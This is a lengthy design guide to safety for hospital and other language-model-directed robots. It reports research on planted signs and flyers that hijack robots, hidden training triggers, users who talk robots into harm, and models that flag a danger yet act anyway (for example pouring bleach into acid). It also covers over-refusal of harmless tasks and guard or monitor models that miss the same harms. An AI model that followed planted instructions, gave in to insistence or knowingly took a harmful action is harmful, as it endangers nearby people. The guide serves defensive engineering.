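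A pressure-sensitive bumper wired to the safety controller is very hard to spoof from a distance. It works only after contact, so it helps most when the robot is moving slowly. It can't protect someone if a raised tray hits them before the bumper does.

Any check that compares sensors will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose the hospital robot compares its scanner with its camera ten times a second for eight hours a day, which makes 288,000 comparisons. Even if only one comparison in 1,000 raises a false alarm, staff will receive 288 alerts a day from each robot and soon ignore them all.

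The robot could instead wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms occurred independently, they would cause an alert only about once in nine and a half years. But a check that detects 90% of deceptive readings would catch only 73% of deceptions lasting exactly three readings (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The two extra readings would also take 0.2 seconds, which adds 52 centimetres to the required distance.

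The robot can use a different threshold for each response. It can slow down at the first disagreement, when a false alarm delays it by a fraction of a second, and stop and alert staff at the third. False alarms also cluster in particular places, because the same glass door will cause camera errors on every pass. The hospital should record where each one happens and correct the map or cover the glass, rather than switch off the check at that door.

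A maker that advertises a detection rate should also give the false-alarm rate from the same test at the same setting, because a check that raises an alarm at every reading would detect every deception. The buyer should ask how long the deceptions lasted and whether any were of a kind the designers had not prepared for. The buyer should also repeat the false-alarm test on its own wards, with low sun in the windows and beds in the corridor.

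## Protect robots that are directed by language models

A robot can photograph a notice correctly but mistake it for an order. This risk mostly affects language-model robots, in which a large AI model trained on text and images interprets instructions or chooses movements. Such a robot may also carry out a harmful order that the same model would refuse in conversation.

### A written plan or direct movements

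In one common design, the model writes a plan and conventional controllers carry it out. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot whose model turns a spoken request to cut an apple into six steps, such as finding the apple and picking up the knife. The hospital robot's interpreter could work this way too. A person or another program can read such a plan before the robot moves.

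The other design uses a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in camera images and words and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that these models can adapt to unfamiliar objects and carry out varied tasks that more specialised robots failed at for decades. But they may leave no written plan to check. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, add that the two models they tested cannot refuse, because movements are their only output.

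A designer can train such a model to hold still instead. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) does this with demonstrations of prohibited tasks, while the model keeps its original movements for permitted tasks. Someone has to think of the prohibited tasks beforehand, so a robot that writes plans is usually easier for a hospital to protect.

Researchers have also begun to let general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, steer a robot arm one movement at a time. These models can refuse in words only if the robot's software lets them.

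### Signs, flyers and other planted instructions

A conventional program stores the destination separately from the camera picture, so words in the picture can't change the destination. A language model receives the maker's rules, the nurse's order and any words in the camera picture together. The maker can tell the model which part is the order, but that explanation is also just text, and training has taught the model to follow instructions in text. Someone can exploit this with a planted instruction, which is text, sound or an image placed where the robot will perceive it and treat it as an instruction. Security researchers also call this prompt injection.

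iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported in June 2026 that the robot security company VicOne had demonstrated the problem at a conference in Taiwan. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When they put a printed flyer in front of the picture, the dog threw a punch. The demonstration shows that a flyer can make a robot attack, but VicOne trained the dog's model itself, so the result doesn't show how many robots on sale would react the same way.

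UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study in which signs misled robots in up to 95.5% of drone object-tracking tests, 81.8% of driving tests and 68.1% of drone-landing tests. The drones flew only in simulation, but printed signs also misled a small robotic car in a university corridor. The researchers used AI to find the most effective wording and appearance for the signs, so these success rates are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary sign.

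In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table of fruit, vegetables and baskets with each of 20 short printed notes on it, and asked three models to plan where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked best, while ordinary labels and a friendly greeting never worked. In 99.9% of the successful cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, so the models had detected the notes and wrongly treated them as authoritative.

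GPT-4o and Gemini were more vulnerable when the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule, probably because the notes could then replace that rule. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on longer, more explicit commands for protection.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
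| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan follows the order | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text in the picture before the model sees it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but a hospital robot that can't see text can't read a room number or a medicine label. A separate program could read the label and pass on only the room number, in a field that can't change the destination. The models tested are also older, and the rates may be quite different for models in robots today.

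### Triggers hidden during training

A hidden trigger is harder to find because the fault is in the model itself. An attacker tampers with the model during training so that it behaves normally until an order contains a certain word or phrase. Researchers at Binghamton University built such a model for a kitchen robot and presented the work at IROS, a robotics conference, in October 2026. The robot cut a plastic apple when the order did not contain the trigger, but made the same cutting motion on a replica of a human hand when it did.

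Patel (2026) points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave* that the researchers had compromised the model on purpose, so adding the trigger to an order for an ordinary robot would do nothing. The danger comes from the supply chain. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, warns that many robot companies don't train their own language models and may use one that somebody else has trained.

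Acceptance tests are unlikely to find the trigger, because a hospital could try 1,000 ordinary orders without ever using the trigger word. Signed updates don't solve the problem either, because a maker can properly sign a model without knowing that its supplier tampered with it. The maker should be able to tell a buyer who trained the model and on what data, but somebody still has to check what the robot is about to do.

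### Harmful orders from ordinary users

A robot directed by a language model can do harm without an attacker. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models on eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each instruction sounded harmless, but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one task, an operator asks the robot to put things in the fridge, and one of them is a *Salmonella* culture that doesn't belong there. The models always had enough information to recognise the danger, and the only safe response was to decline and tell a person.

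When Alt asked in a chat what an imagined robot should do, the models chose the harmful action in 14% of trials. When they controlled a simulated arm, the figure was 47%. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, whose makers let anyone download and run them:

| Model | Harmful action in chat | Harmful action with the simulated arm | Harmless tasks left undone in robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
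| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% | 11–31% | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

The table gives ranges for some models because Alt does. Leaving a harmless task undone is a false refusal if the robot was too cautious, but over a third of these cases came after the robot failed at an action, such as reaching for an object that was too far away. Even so, no model did well on both measures. In robot control, each model either acted harmfully in at least a quarter of the dangerous trials or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks undone.

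In 73% of the harmful trials, the models' output or visible reasoning had flagged the danger beforehand. In one simulated trial, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but poured it anyway. It then mentioned the gas in its report, which would have been too late to protect anyone nearby.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on a physical robot. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, has five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated arm. On the real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they set the position of the gripper. In simulation, telling the models what the objects were didn't make them refuse more often.

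Some models misidentified an object, and others identified it but missed the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bottles of ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials, and tried to pour the two chemicals together in 18 of those 21.

### Why a refusal in conversation doesn't carry over

Developers mainly use conversations to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and in conversation the wording often shows that a request is harmful. Whether an order to a robot is harmful depends much more on the robot's surroundings. As George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania explains in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, it is fine to pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Alt suggests that the closed models may have held up better because their developers' safety training covers more than conversation. This is plausible, but the developers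 would have to confirm it.

The software around the model matters too. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control a cheap robot arm and gave it orders such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The software repeatedly requested the next movement towards the goal, and the model could give up only if the goal was impossible. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four; the other 11 failed because the arm was clumsy. Across 464 requests for a movement, the model's notes and reasoning summaries mentioned the harm only three times.

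The same GPT-6 Astra did much better in Alt's tests, where it could speak to the operator and stop at any time. The tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the extra options caused the improvement. But they are easy to add, and the hospital robot's interpreter should always be able to choose "ask a person" or "decline" instead of another movement.

Giving the robot a safe way to do the job also helps. When Alt added one, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, harmful actions in robot control fell from 40% to 25%. The two GPT models still declined or asked a question in 84% of these trials, so they prevented harm partly by doing less work.

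Models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Across all the models, those that refused more harmless instructions were not significantly better at refusing harmful ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the safer models tended to refuse more harmless instructions. A buyer should ask for the refusal rates on both harmful and harmless instructions for the exact model in the robot.

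### Users who talk the robot into harm

In 2024, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania built a program that searched for ways to persuade robots to take harmful actions. The ASSET Center's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that the program succeeded in every test on three systems within days. Current models can be more resistant, but ordinary persuasion works on some of them.

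Whenever a model declined a dangerous task, Alt had a scripted operator insist up to three times. The operator first offered reassurance, then claimed responsibility and finally repeated the request, without adding any information about the danger. In chat, 10% of the refusals ended in the harmful action, compared with 22% in robot control. Most of the models that gave in did so after the first reassurance.

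Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original order in only two of 220 dangerous robot-control trials, but obeyed in another 54 after the operator insisted. The GPT models never gave in during 1,131 trials with an insistent operator, including those in chat. A buyer who tests each dangerous order only once would miss most of Claude's failures. The operator's replies were scripted, so a person who adapted to the model's answers might succeed more often.

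Users can also hide a harmful purpose behind an ordinary task. Karne and Balaji gave robots simple kitchen tasks and added a reason, such as making a dog sick. One vision-language-action model, π0.5, completed about 95–97% of the tasks whether the reason was harmless, implied harm or stated it directly.

The other model failed all 560 tasks that came with a reason, including the harmless ones, because it could not handle the extra sentence. It would look safe in a test that used only harmful orders. *HazardArena* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each dangerous task with a safe one that needs the same movements. A hospital can do the same in its own tests.

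### Screen the order before the robot moves

A text guard is a separate model that reads orders and flags harmful ones. The three main guards that Karne and Balaji tested flagged 92–98% of the bluntly harmful orders, but at most 6% of those that only implied harm. People recognised the harm in 82% of the implied-harm orders. The guards had been set for chatbots, so Karne and Balaji tried new settings based on harmless robot orders. To stop more than half of the implied-harm runs, most guards had to flag about 10% of the harmless orders. In a hospital with 500 orders a day, that would mean about 50 false alarms.

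Grover got better results by showing GPT-6 Astra the same camera pictures it had before its first movement and asking whether it would carry out the order. It declined all 15 harmful orders and accepted all 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The dangers were also obvious from the orders themselves, and Grover used recorded pictures rather than a moving robot.

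The robot should repeat this check whenever something relevant changes, such as a new object coming into view or a person entering the room. In RoboHarm, only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun.

### Check the plan, not just the order

A plan checker examines the planned actions before the robot carries them out. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Binghamton researchers' version, which has the same name as the paper. The checker first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from its description of the room. A language model then checks each action in turn. If the action passes, another request to the model updates a record of each object's location and state.

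The record matters because harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan. Suppose a robot puts a patient's medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away. Throwing away an empty box is harmless, so the checker needs a record of what is inside. PROTEA's judge also checks the planned actions rather than the spoken order, so a trigger word in the order doesn't necessarily reach the judge.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on household plans, some of which they had altered to include harmful steps. With three weaker judge models, PROTEA caught substantially more of the harmful plans than a simple check that showed the model the whole plan at once. With three stronger models, it caught about the same share and raised more false alarms:

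| Judge model | Harmful plans caught: simple check | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Alarms that were correct: simple check | Alarms that were correct: PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

The stronger models treated single steps, such as walking towards a rubbish bin, as suspicious. A hospital that uses one of these models may get better results by showing it the whole plan instead of one step at a time. Newer models might behave differently, so the maker should test both methods on the model it intends to use.

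In a hospital, a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct because harmful plans are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 plans are harmful, and a checker catches nine of them but also rejects 5% of the harmless plans. Staff would receive about 500 false alarms and nine correct ones, so the checker would need to use the hospital's records to resolve most of the doubtful cases without alerting staff.

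Step-by-step checking also takes time. PROTEA needs two requests to the model for each safe action, so checking a ten-step plan would take about 20 seconds if each request took one second. That delay is acceptable before a delivery leaves the pharmacy but far too long when a robot is about to hit someone, so the motion monitor has to work separately.

### Turn safety rules into constraints

A plan checker can also use written rules that a program tests exactly. *RoboGuard*, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), starts with general safety rules and uses a protected language model to apply them to the robot's surroundings. For the hospital robot, "do not block emergency exits" might become "never stop within two metres of door 4". The model writes these specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. A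 program then checks the plan against them and changes any part that conflicts, keeping as close as it can to what the user wanted.

In simulations and tests on real robots, where people tried to persuade the robot to cause harm, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. It did not make the robot worse at carrying out safe plans. The constraints are exact, but the model that writes them can still make a mistake. If the model leaves door 4 off the list, the program will let the robot park there.

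*RoboSafe* (2025) also turns safety knowledge into rules that a program can run. With these rules, robot agents refused about 90% of unsafe instructions on average. They did not refuse the other 10%, so a hospital should combine such rules with other protections.

Some rules also have to hold while the robot is working. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses a monitor that checks conditions before and after every action. For example, the drawer must be closed before the robot sets off and stay closed on the way. If a condition fails, the monitor halts the task and rejects every later action, so the language model can't override the halt by writing a new plan.

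### Label the sources and limit the actions

A language model can't reliably identify who wrote a piece of text, but the software that delivers the text can usually identify its source and attach a label such as "operator", "camera" or "microphone". A separate program can then use the labels to determine what each source may change. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that the label also record how recent the information is and which actions it may influence.

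*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) combines such labels with a short list of permitted actions. In its example, a hospital robot takes medicine from the pharmacy to a nurse's station. Before it leaves, the operator approves a digitally signed list that names the robot, the package, the destination, the permitted areas and the latest delivery time. If the robot then passes a notice with a different destination, the language model may propose going there, but the program rejects the change because only the operator or a supervisor can authorise it. Each action must also pass a separate safety check.

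Chepuri and Srivastava tried to mislead two language models in 240 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 109 of them, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. In a separate test, it accepted all seven harmless actions, but seven are too few to rule out that it would reject a third of harmless actions. They have not yet tested the system on a robot or in a full simulation.

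A short list can also be too strict. The notice may be genuine and the station may have closed an hour ago. The robot should then wait and ask the operator for a new signed list, which takes longer than following the notice.

The list controls what the robot may do, but a permitted action can still be harmful. For example, the list might allow "Put the item in the fridge" when the item is the *Salmonella* culture. If the operator approves the wrong destination, the program will enforce it. If the robot's software places it in ward 5 when it is in ward 6, its actions may also pass every check.

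### Why a second model may miss the same danger

If the language model accepts 10% of harmful orders and a checker misses 10%, 1% get through both, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. If their mistakes are related and the checker misses half of the harmful orders that the model accepts, 5% get through.

Language models often learn from similar text and undergo similar safety training, so they are likely to make related mistakes. In tests on chatbots, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that models and their monitors tended to miss the same harmful requests, because both judged harm partly by how openly the request stated it. Adding a second monitor barely helped once Karne allowed for the extra false alarms.

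Training a language model to control a robot may weaken its ability to recognise harmful orders. Karne and Balaji looked for signs of harmful intent in the internal calculations of several models. A simple test separated harmful from harmless orders almost perfectly in the original language models, but less well after training for robot control. The drop was largest when the order only implied harm. The test may have relied partly on particular words, and the information may still exist in a form that the test couldn't read. For now, though, makers shouldn't assume that a model trained to control a robot recognises harmful orders as well as the original model did.

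A hidden trigger could defeat both the planning model and its checker if they come from the same compromised supplier and the trigger reaches both. PROTEA's design assumes that its judge is trustworthy. A maker can reduce the risk by choosing a checker from a different developer and showing it the plan without the original conversation, which also prevents a user from trying to persuade it directly. But the checker then can't see a harmful purpose that the user mentioned, so the robot still needs a separate check of the user's order.

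The most useful second check may come from a program that doesn't use a language model. Alt suggests comparing each action with the laboratory's records before the robot pours or puts down anything. Similarly, the hospital robot could look up whether a ward is in isolation. The check would fail if staff forgot to update the record, but no notice, reassurance or trigger word in the robot's order could change the result.

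## Settle who may instruct the robot, and about what

In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz imagine a care robot that accompanies an elderly woman to a park. She dozes off on a bench, and a passing prankster orders the robot to buy him a pizza. The robot has to obey people, so it leaves her alone and goes looking for a pizzeria.

A program that screens orders for harmful content would allow this one, because buying a pizza is harmless. The order is wrong because the prankster has no authority to give it, and because the woman needs the robot beside her. If her daughter, who may instruct the robot, had phoned in the same order, a check on the speaker's authority would have allowed it, and the woman would still have been left alone. The robot has to check authority first, but it also has to check what it would leave undone by obeying.

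### Authority by role

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, wrote authority into a robot's software as logical rules. In these rules, α is the robot, β is the person speaking and φ is what that person wants done. The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "therefore". The rule for supervisors is:

**want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₁(α, β, φ)**

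If a supervisor wants something done, the robot is obliged to do it, unless only administrators may order it. Another rule covers those reserved goals:

**want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₂(α, β, φ)**

One valid role is enough to oblige the robot:

**obl₁(α, β, φ) ∨ … ∨ oblₙ(α, β, φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)**

In the hospital, a nurse would count as a supervisor, and ordering a higher speed limit would be up to administrators. The prankster has neither role, so his order creates no obligation. Even when an order does create an obligation, the robot may have a good reason to refuse, such as danger.

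These rules have two gaps. Read literally, the administrator's rule covers only reserved goals, so an administrator who isn't also listed as a supervisor couldn't order an ordinary delivery. The rules also don't limit roles by time or place. A nurse visiting her sick mother on a day off still counts as a nurse, and could have the robot bring medicine to the bedside. The hospital should tie each role to a shift and a ward.

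Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, describe a robot that first considers whether the speaker may instruct it at all, then whether the speaker may do so in this situation. A traffic guard, for instance, may tell a robot to wait at a crossing but not what to buy.

In one demonstration, a person with general authority asks the robot for a mug. The robot answers that it should not hand over the mug without permission from Ravenna, who owns it. This works because somebody has recorded who owns the mug, and recording ownership for a whole hospital would be a lot of work.

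In another, a person tells a robot without rear sensors to walk backwards. When it declines, the person says the area behind it is safe, but the robot replies that it can't know this because it doesn't trust the speaker. Being allowed to give a robot orders is therefore separate from being trusted to tell it facts. A porter might be allowed to send the hospital robot to ward 6, while only an infection-control nurse can tell it that ward 6 is no longer in isolation.

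### A permission table for the hospital robot

A hospital could start with a table like this one and adjust it with the staff of each ward:

| Who asks | Stop | Fetch an item | Enter a ward | Carry medicine | Change limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Own ward, and others that are open | Yes, with a badge and PIN | No |
| Patient | Yes | Items a nurse has approved for that patient | No | No | No |
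| Visitor | Yes | No, but the robot passes the request to a nurse | No | No | No |
| Child | Yes | Same as a visitor, even if the child is a patient | No | No | No |
| Technician | Yes | Test items during a repair visit | Only if the ward agrees | No | Yes, at the robot, with a physical key and the operator's approval |
| Remote operator | Yes | Can reassign deliveries | Only wards that hospital records show as open | Can complete an approved delivery but not redirect it | No |

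Anyone may ask the robot to stop, but stopping only pauses the delivery. Only a nurse or the operator may cancel it. Patients may request only items on an approved list, because even a glass of water can be dangerous for someone about to have an operation.

The robot should decline any instruction the table doesn't allow. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) shows the opposite approach, in which an owner tells a robot not to take orders from a man called Rick and the robot still obeys everyone else. That may suit a family that wants to exclude one person. In a hospital, the robot would obey any stranger, and it would obey Rick whenever it failed to recognise him.

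As with planted instructions, an ordinary program rather than the language model should check permissions. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) cites findings that language models often ignore the intended ranking of instructions, yet strongly obey social cues such as authority. Newer models may do better, but the robot shouldn't rely on its model to refuse a visitor who claims to be the senior consultant.

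The table can't stop people from abusing permissions they have. Briggs and Scheutz warn that a disgruntled employee might trick an industrial robot into causing havoc and make it look like a malfunction. A log of who gave each order, and how the robot identified them, would at least help investigators.

### When people with authority disagree

Two nurses can give the robot binding orders to go to different places, and the role rules don't rank one nurse above the other. If the robot followed the latest order, it could keep turning back and forth in the corridor.

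*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social skills in everyday situations, counts a robot as failing if it simply carries out one side's request in a conflict. The robot should name the people affected or the rule that applies, then suggest a compromise, propose who goes first, or refuse. In one example, a person picks up the only pair of scissors just before the robot can fetch it for somebody else, and the robot points out that the other person had asked for it.

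Giving each person authority over a different matter prevents many hospital disputes. The sender decides what goes in the drawer and where it should go, and the nurse in charge of a ward decides whether the robot may come in. A request to stop overrides a request to move. When two nurses want the same robot at once, the one with the more urgent need should get it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a nurse robot that sets aside one patient's request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest.

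Most cases will be less clear, and both nurses may say their request is urgent. The robot could then wait against the wall and call the shift leader. If nobody answers within a minute, it should take the earlier request, because waiting longer would make both deliveries late.

The owner and the user can disagree too. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a passenger who tells a robot taxi to drive off-road, which is safe for the passenger but would damage the car. They ask "whose machine is this to damage?" and leave the question open. For an ordinary trip, the owner's wishes should probably prevail because the owner pays for the repair, but that reasoning doesn't hold if the passenger is fleeing a fire.

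Ownership also gives no authority over the user's private life. Suppose a daughter buys a care robot for her mother and wants it to send her video from her mother's bedroom, but her mother refuses. The daughter may decide about repairs and subscriptions, but if her mother can make her own decisions, the robot should keep the camera off. The maker should ask about such matters when the family sets up the robot, before a disagreement starts.

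### Delegated and expired authority

*Setting Up Pepper For Autonomous Navigation And Personalized Interaction With Users* (2017) describes a demonstration in which the social robot Pepper obeyed only people whose faces were on its list. It refused a stranger who asked for a hug. A trusted user then told Pepper to add him. Once the stranger had entered his name on a tablet and had his picture taken, he could give Pepper tasks too.

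This is fine for hugs, but in a hospital, a nurse should be able to pass on only permissions she holds herself, and only for a particular task or until the end of her shift. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) likewise proposes that an interface show who has control, over what and for how long. This would help a nurse who comes on duty and finds a robot already working for somebody else.

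The signed task list that Chepuri and Srivastava propose can enforce such limits. Once the list expires, the program rejects further actions with the reason "EXPIRED", so staff know to renew the approval instead of calling a technician.

An approval can also expire while the robot is in a corridor with morphine in its drawer. The robot shouldn't deliver the morphine, but it shouldn't stay in the corridor either. Chepuri and Srivastava allow the list to include alternatives, such as two approved corridors, as long as they are listed before anyone signs. The hospital could add a return to the pharmacy with the drawer locked, and give that return a later deadline.

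### A real emergency, reported by a stranger

A visitor shouts to the robot that a man has collapsed in room 12. She has no authority to send the robot anywhere, but she may well be right. Scheutz and colleagues make a similar point about a stranger in a supermarket who tells a robot that an aisle is blocked. The stranger can't give the robot orders, but taking another aisle may still be sensible.

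The hospital robot should treat her words as a report. It can pull over to clear the corridor, alert the nurses and play back what she said. If she is wrong, a nurse makes an unnecessary trip to room 12. Unlocking the medicine drawer would need much stronger evidence, because someone could use a false report to steal drugs. The same approach works for a visitor who needs to get a wheelchair past. She can't steer the robot, but it can treat "move aside" as information that it is in the way.

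*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes, among its defences, a policy under which the robot acts on spoken commands and safety alerts only in the registered operator's voice and logs the rest. Another policy requires three consistent signals within five seconds before the robot acts on a spoken safety command. The hospital robot could travel up to five metres in that time. These policies make it harder to halt a robot with false alarms, but they would also make it ignore a patient shouting "stop", or respond too late.

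### How the robot can tell who is asking

The speaker's name only identifies which row of the permissions table applies. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats authorisation as a separate step that determines which otherwise valid plans the system may carry out.

A badge shows that the badge is present but not who is carrying it, and an app shows only that someone has logged in on that phone. Faces and voices are harder to share, but the robot can only estimate how well they match a stored sample. A stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more authorized people. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of authorized people rejected.

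*Team HYU ASML ROBOVOX SP Cup 2024 System Description* (2024) reports an equal error rate of 6.46% for recognising speakers from a mobile robot amid noise and echoes, which placed second on the competition's public leaderboard. At that rate, a hospital robot given 500 spoken orders a day by staff would wrongly reject about 32 of them and accept about one impostor in 15.

The hospital could set a stricter threshold. In March 2021, Biometric Update reported an outside test in which a voice system from ID R&D accepted only one wrong speaker in 50,000 but rejected 9.9% of the right ones. At that rate, the system would reject about 50 legitimate orders a day at the hospital.

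Faces usually identify people more accurately than voices, and combining the two works better still. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, reports equal error rates of 4.18% for voice, 2.07% for faces and 0.83% for both, in a 2024 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, by Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), confirms that combining the two brought significant improvements. But the systems worked from recordings, and a surgical mask hides much of a nurse's face from the camera.

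Face recognition can be far more accurate with posed photographs. Biometric Update reported in August 2020 that the best algorithms in a NIST test missed about 0.25–0.35% of true matches on visa photos, at a setting that allowed one false match in a million.

Error rates like these usually describe a comparison with one person. If the robot searches a list of 2,000 employees, and each comparison has a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, a visitor has about an 18% chance of matching somebody (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). If the robot asks for a badge first, it compares the face only with the badge's owner, and the chance stays at one in 10,000.

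### Why a voice alone is weak evidence

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs. A speaker check set to accept only one wrong speaker in 10,000 accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the cloned speech, depending on the program. They tested only one speaker-recognition model, which they had trained themselves, so a commercial product might do better or worse.

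Software that detects artificial speech only partly solves the problem. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on voices from the programs it had trained on, but 24.84% on voices from eight other programs. Background noise raised the 0.83% rate to 16.24%, although training with noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. A nurse standing nearby may not notice the fake either, since *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) found that ordinary listeners detect modern cloned voices only slightly better than chance.

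Scheutz and colleagues point out that a robot can also accidentally help an impostor by naming the people it trusts, which shows them whose voice to imitate. It is safer for the robot to say "Please ask at the nurses' station" than "I need Ravenna's permission".

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) rule out voice comparison for logging in to US government online services. They allow other biometric checks, such as face recognition, only together with a physical authenticator. The reasoning also applies to hospital robots, though the rules themselves don't. Faces and voices aren't secret, and the usual error rates don't account for deliberate impersonation. NIST also notes that a camera can capture the face of someone who doesn't intend to log in. A nurse who walks past while a visitor is giving the robot an order hasn't approved that order, so the robot should ask her to tap her badge.

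### What strict checks cost people in a hurry

NIST says a biometric system should fail to recognise the right person less than 5% of the time. A second try often helps, but not if the cause is a mask or a dark corridor. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system also has adequate checks for fakes, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. That delay is reasonable for a tax account, but too long for a nurse who needs a defibrillator.

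Voice checks may also fail to recognize the patients who most need help. A stroke can slur a patient's speech, and someone short of breath may not sound like the sample the robot recorded on admission. NIST requires an alternative that doesn't use biometrics, and a call button by the bed would be enough.

The hospital can avoid most of these delays in emergencies by matching each check to the possible harm. Stopping the robot or calling a nurse needs no identification. Anyone with a staff badge could send the robot for emergency equipment, and a supervisor would review the log the next day. Somebody will occasionally misuse a borrowed badge, but it would give them access to equipment such as a defibrillator, not to drugs such as morphine. Before settling on the checks for medicine, the hospital should time nurses using them on a night shift, in masks and gloves, with the badge reader in its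 planned location.

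## Decide whether an instruction is unsuitable

A nurse with the right badge can still give the robot an unsuitable instruction, one it should not carry out as given. The robot may be unable to do the task, the speaker may lack authority, the task may do harm or break a norm (a law, a house rule or a moral principle), or something more important may come first. The reason determines what should happen next. If the robot can't make a delivery because its battery is flat, the nurse should send another robot, but that would not help if the delivery itself would injure a patient.

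### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz proposed that a robot should accept an instruction only if it meets five conditions. They adapted them from linguistics, where similar conditions explain when a request makes sense:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do the task? The hospital robot has no program for changing a dressing.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do the task, now and normally? With a flat battery it can't deliver anything now, and without arms it can never lift a patient.
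3. Goal priority and timing: can it do the task right now? It may be halfway through an urgent delivery.
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this for this speaker? The hospital's permission table answers that.
5. Normative permissibility: would the task violate a norm?

Even the knowledge condition gets difficult if the robot can learn. It would then have to work out whether it could learn the task, who could teach it, and whether the speaker would wait for it to learn.

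The robot must also check its plan for carrying out the order. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a robot for one more floor plank and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The request itself was acceptable, so a check of the wording alone would have approved it.

### The rules behind a refusal

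Briggs and Scheutz wrote the decision to adopt a goal in the same notation as their role rules. Here per(α, ¬φ) means that the robot α has permission not to pursue the goal φ:

**obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)**

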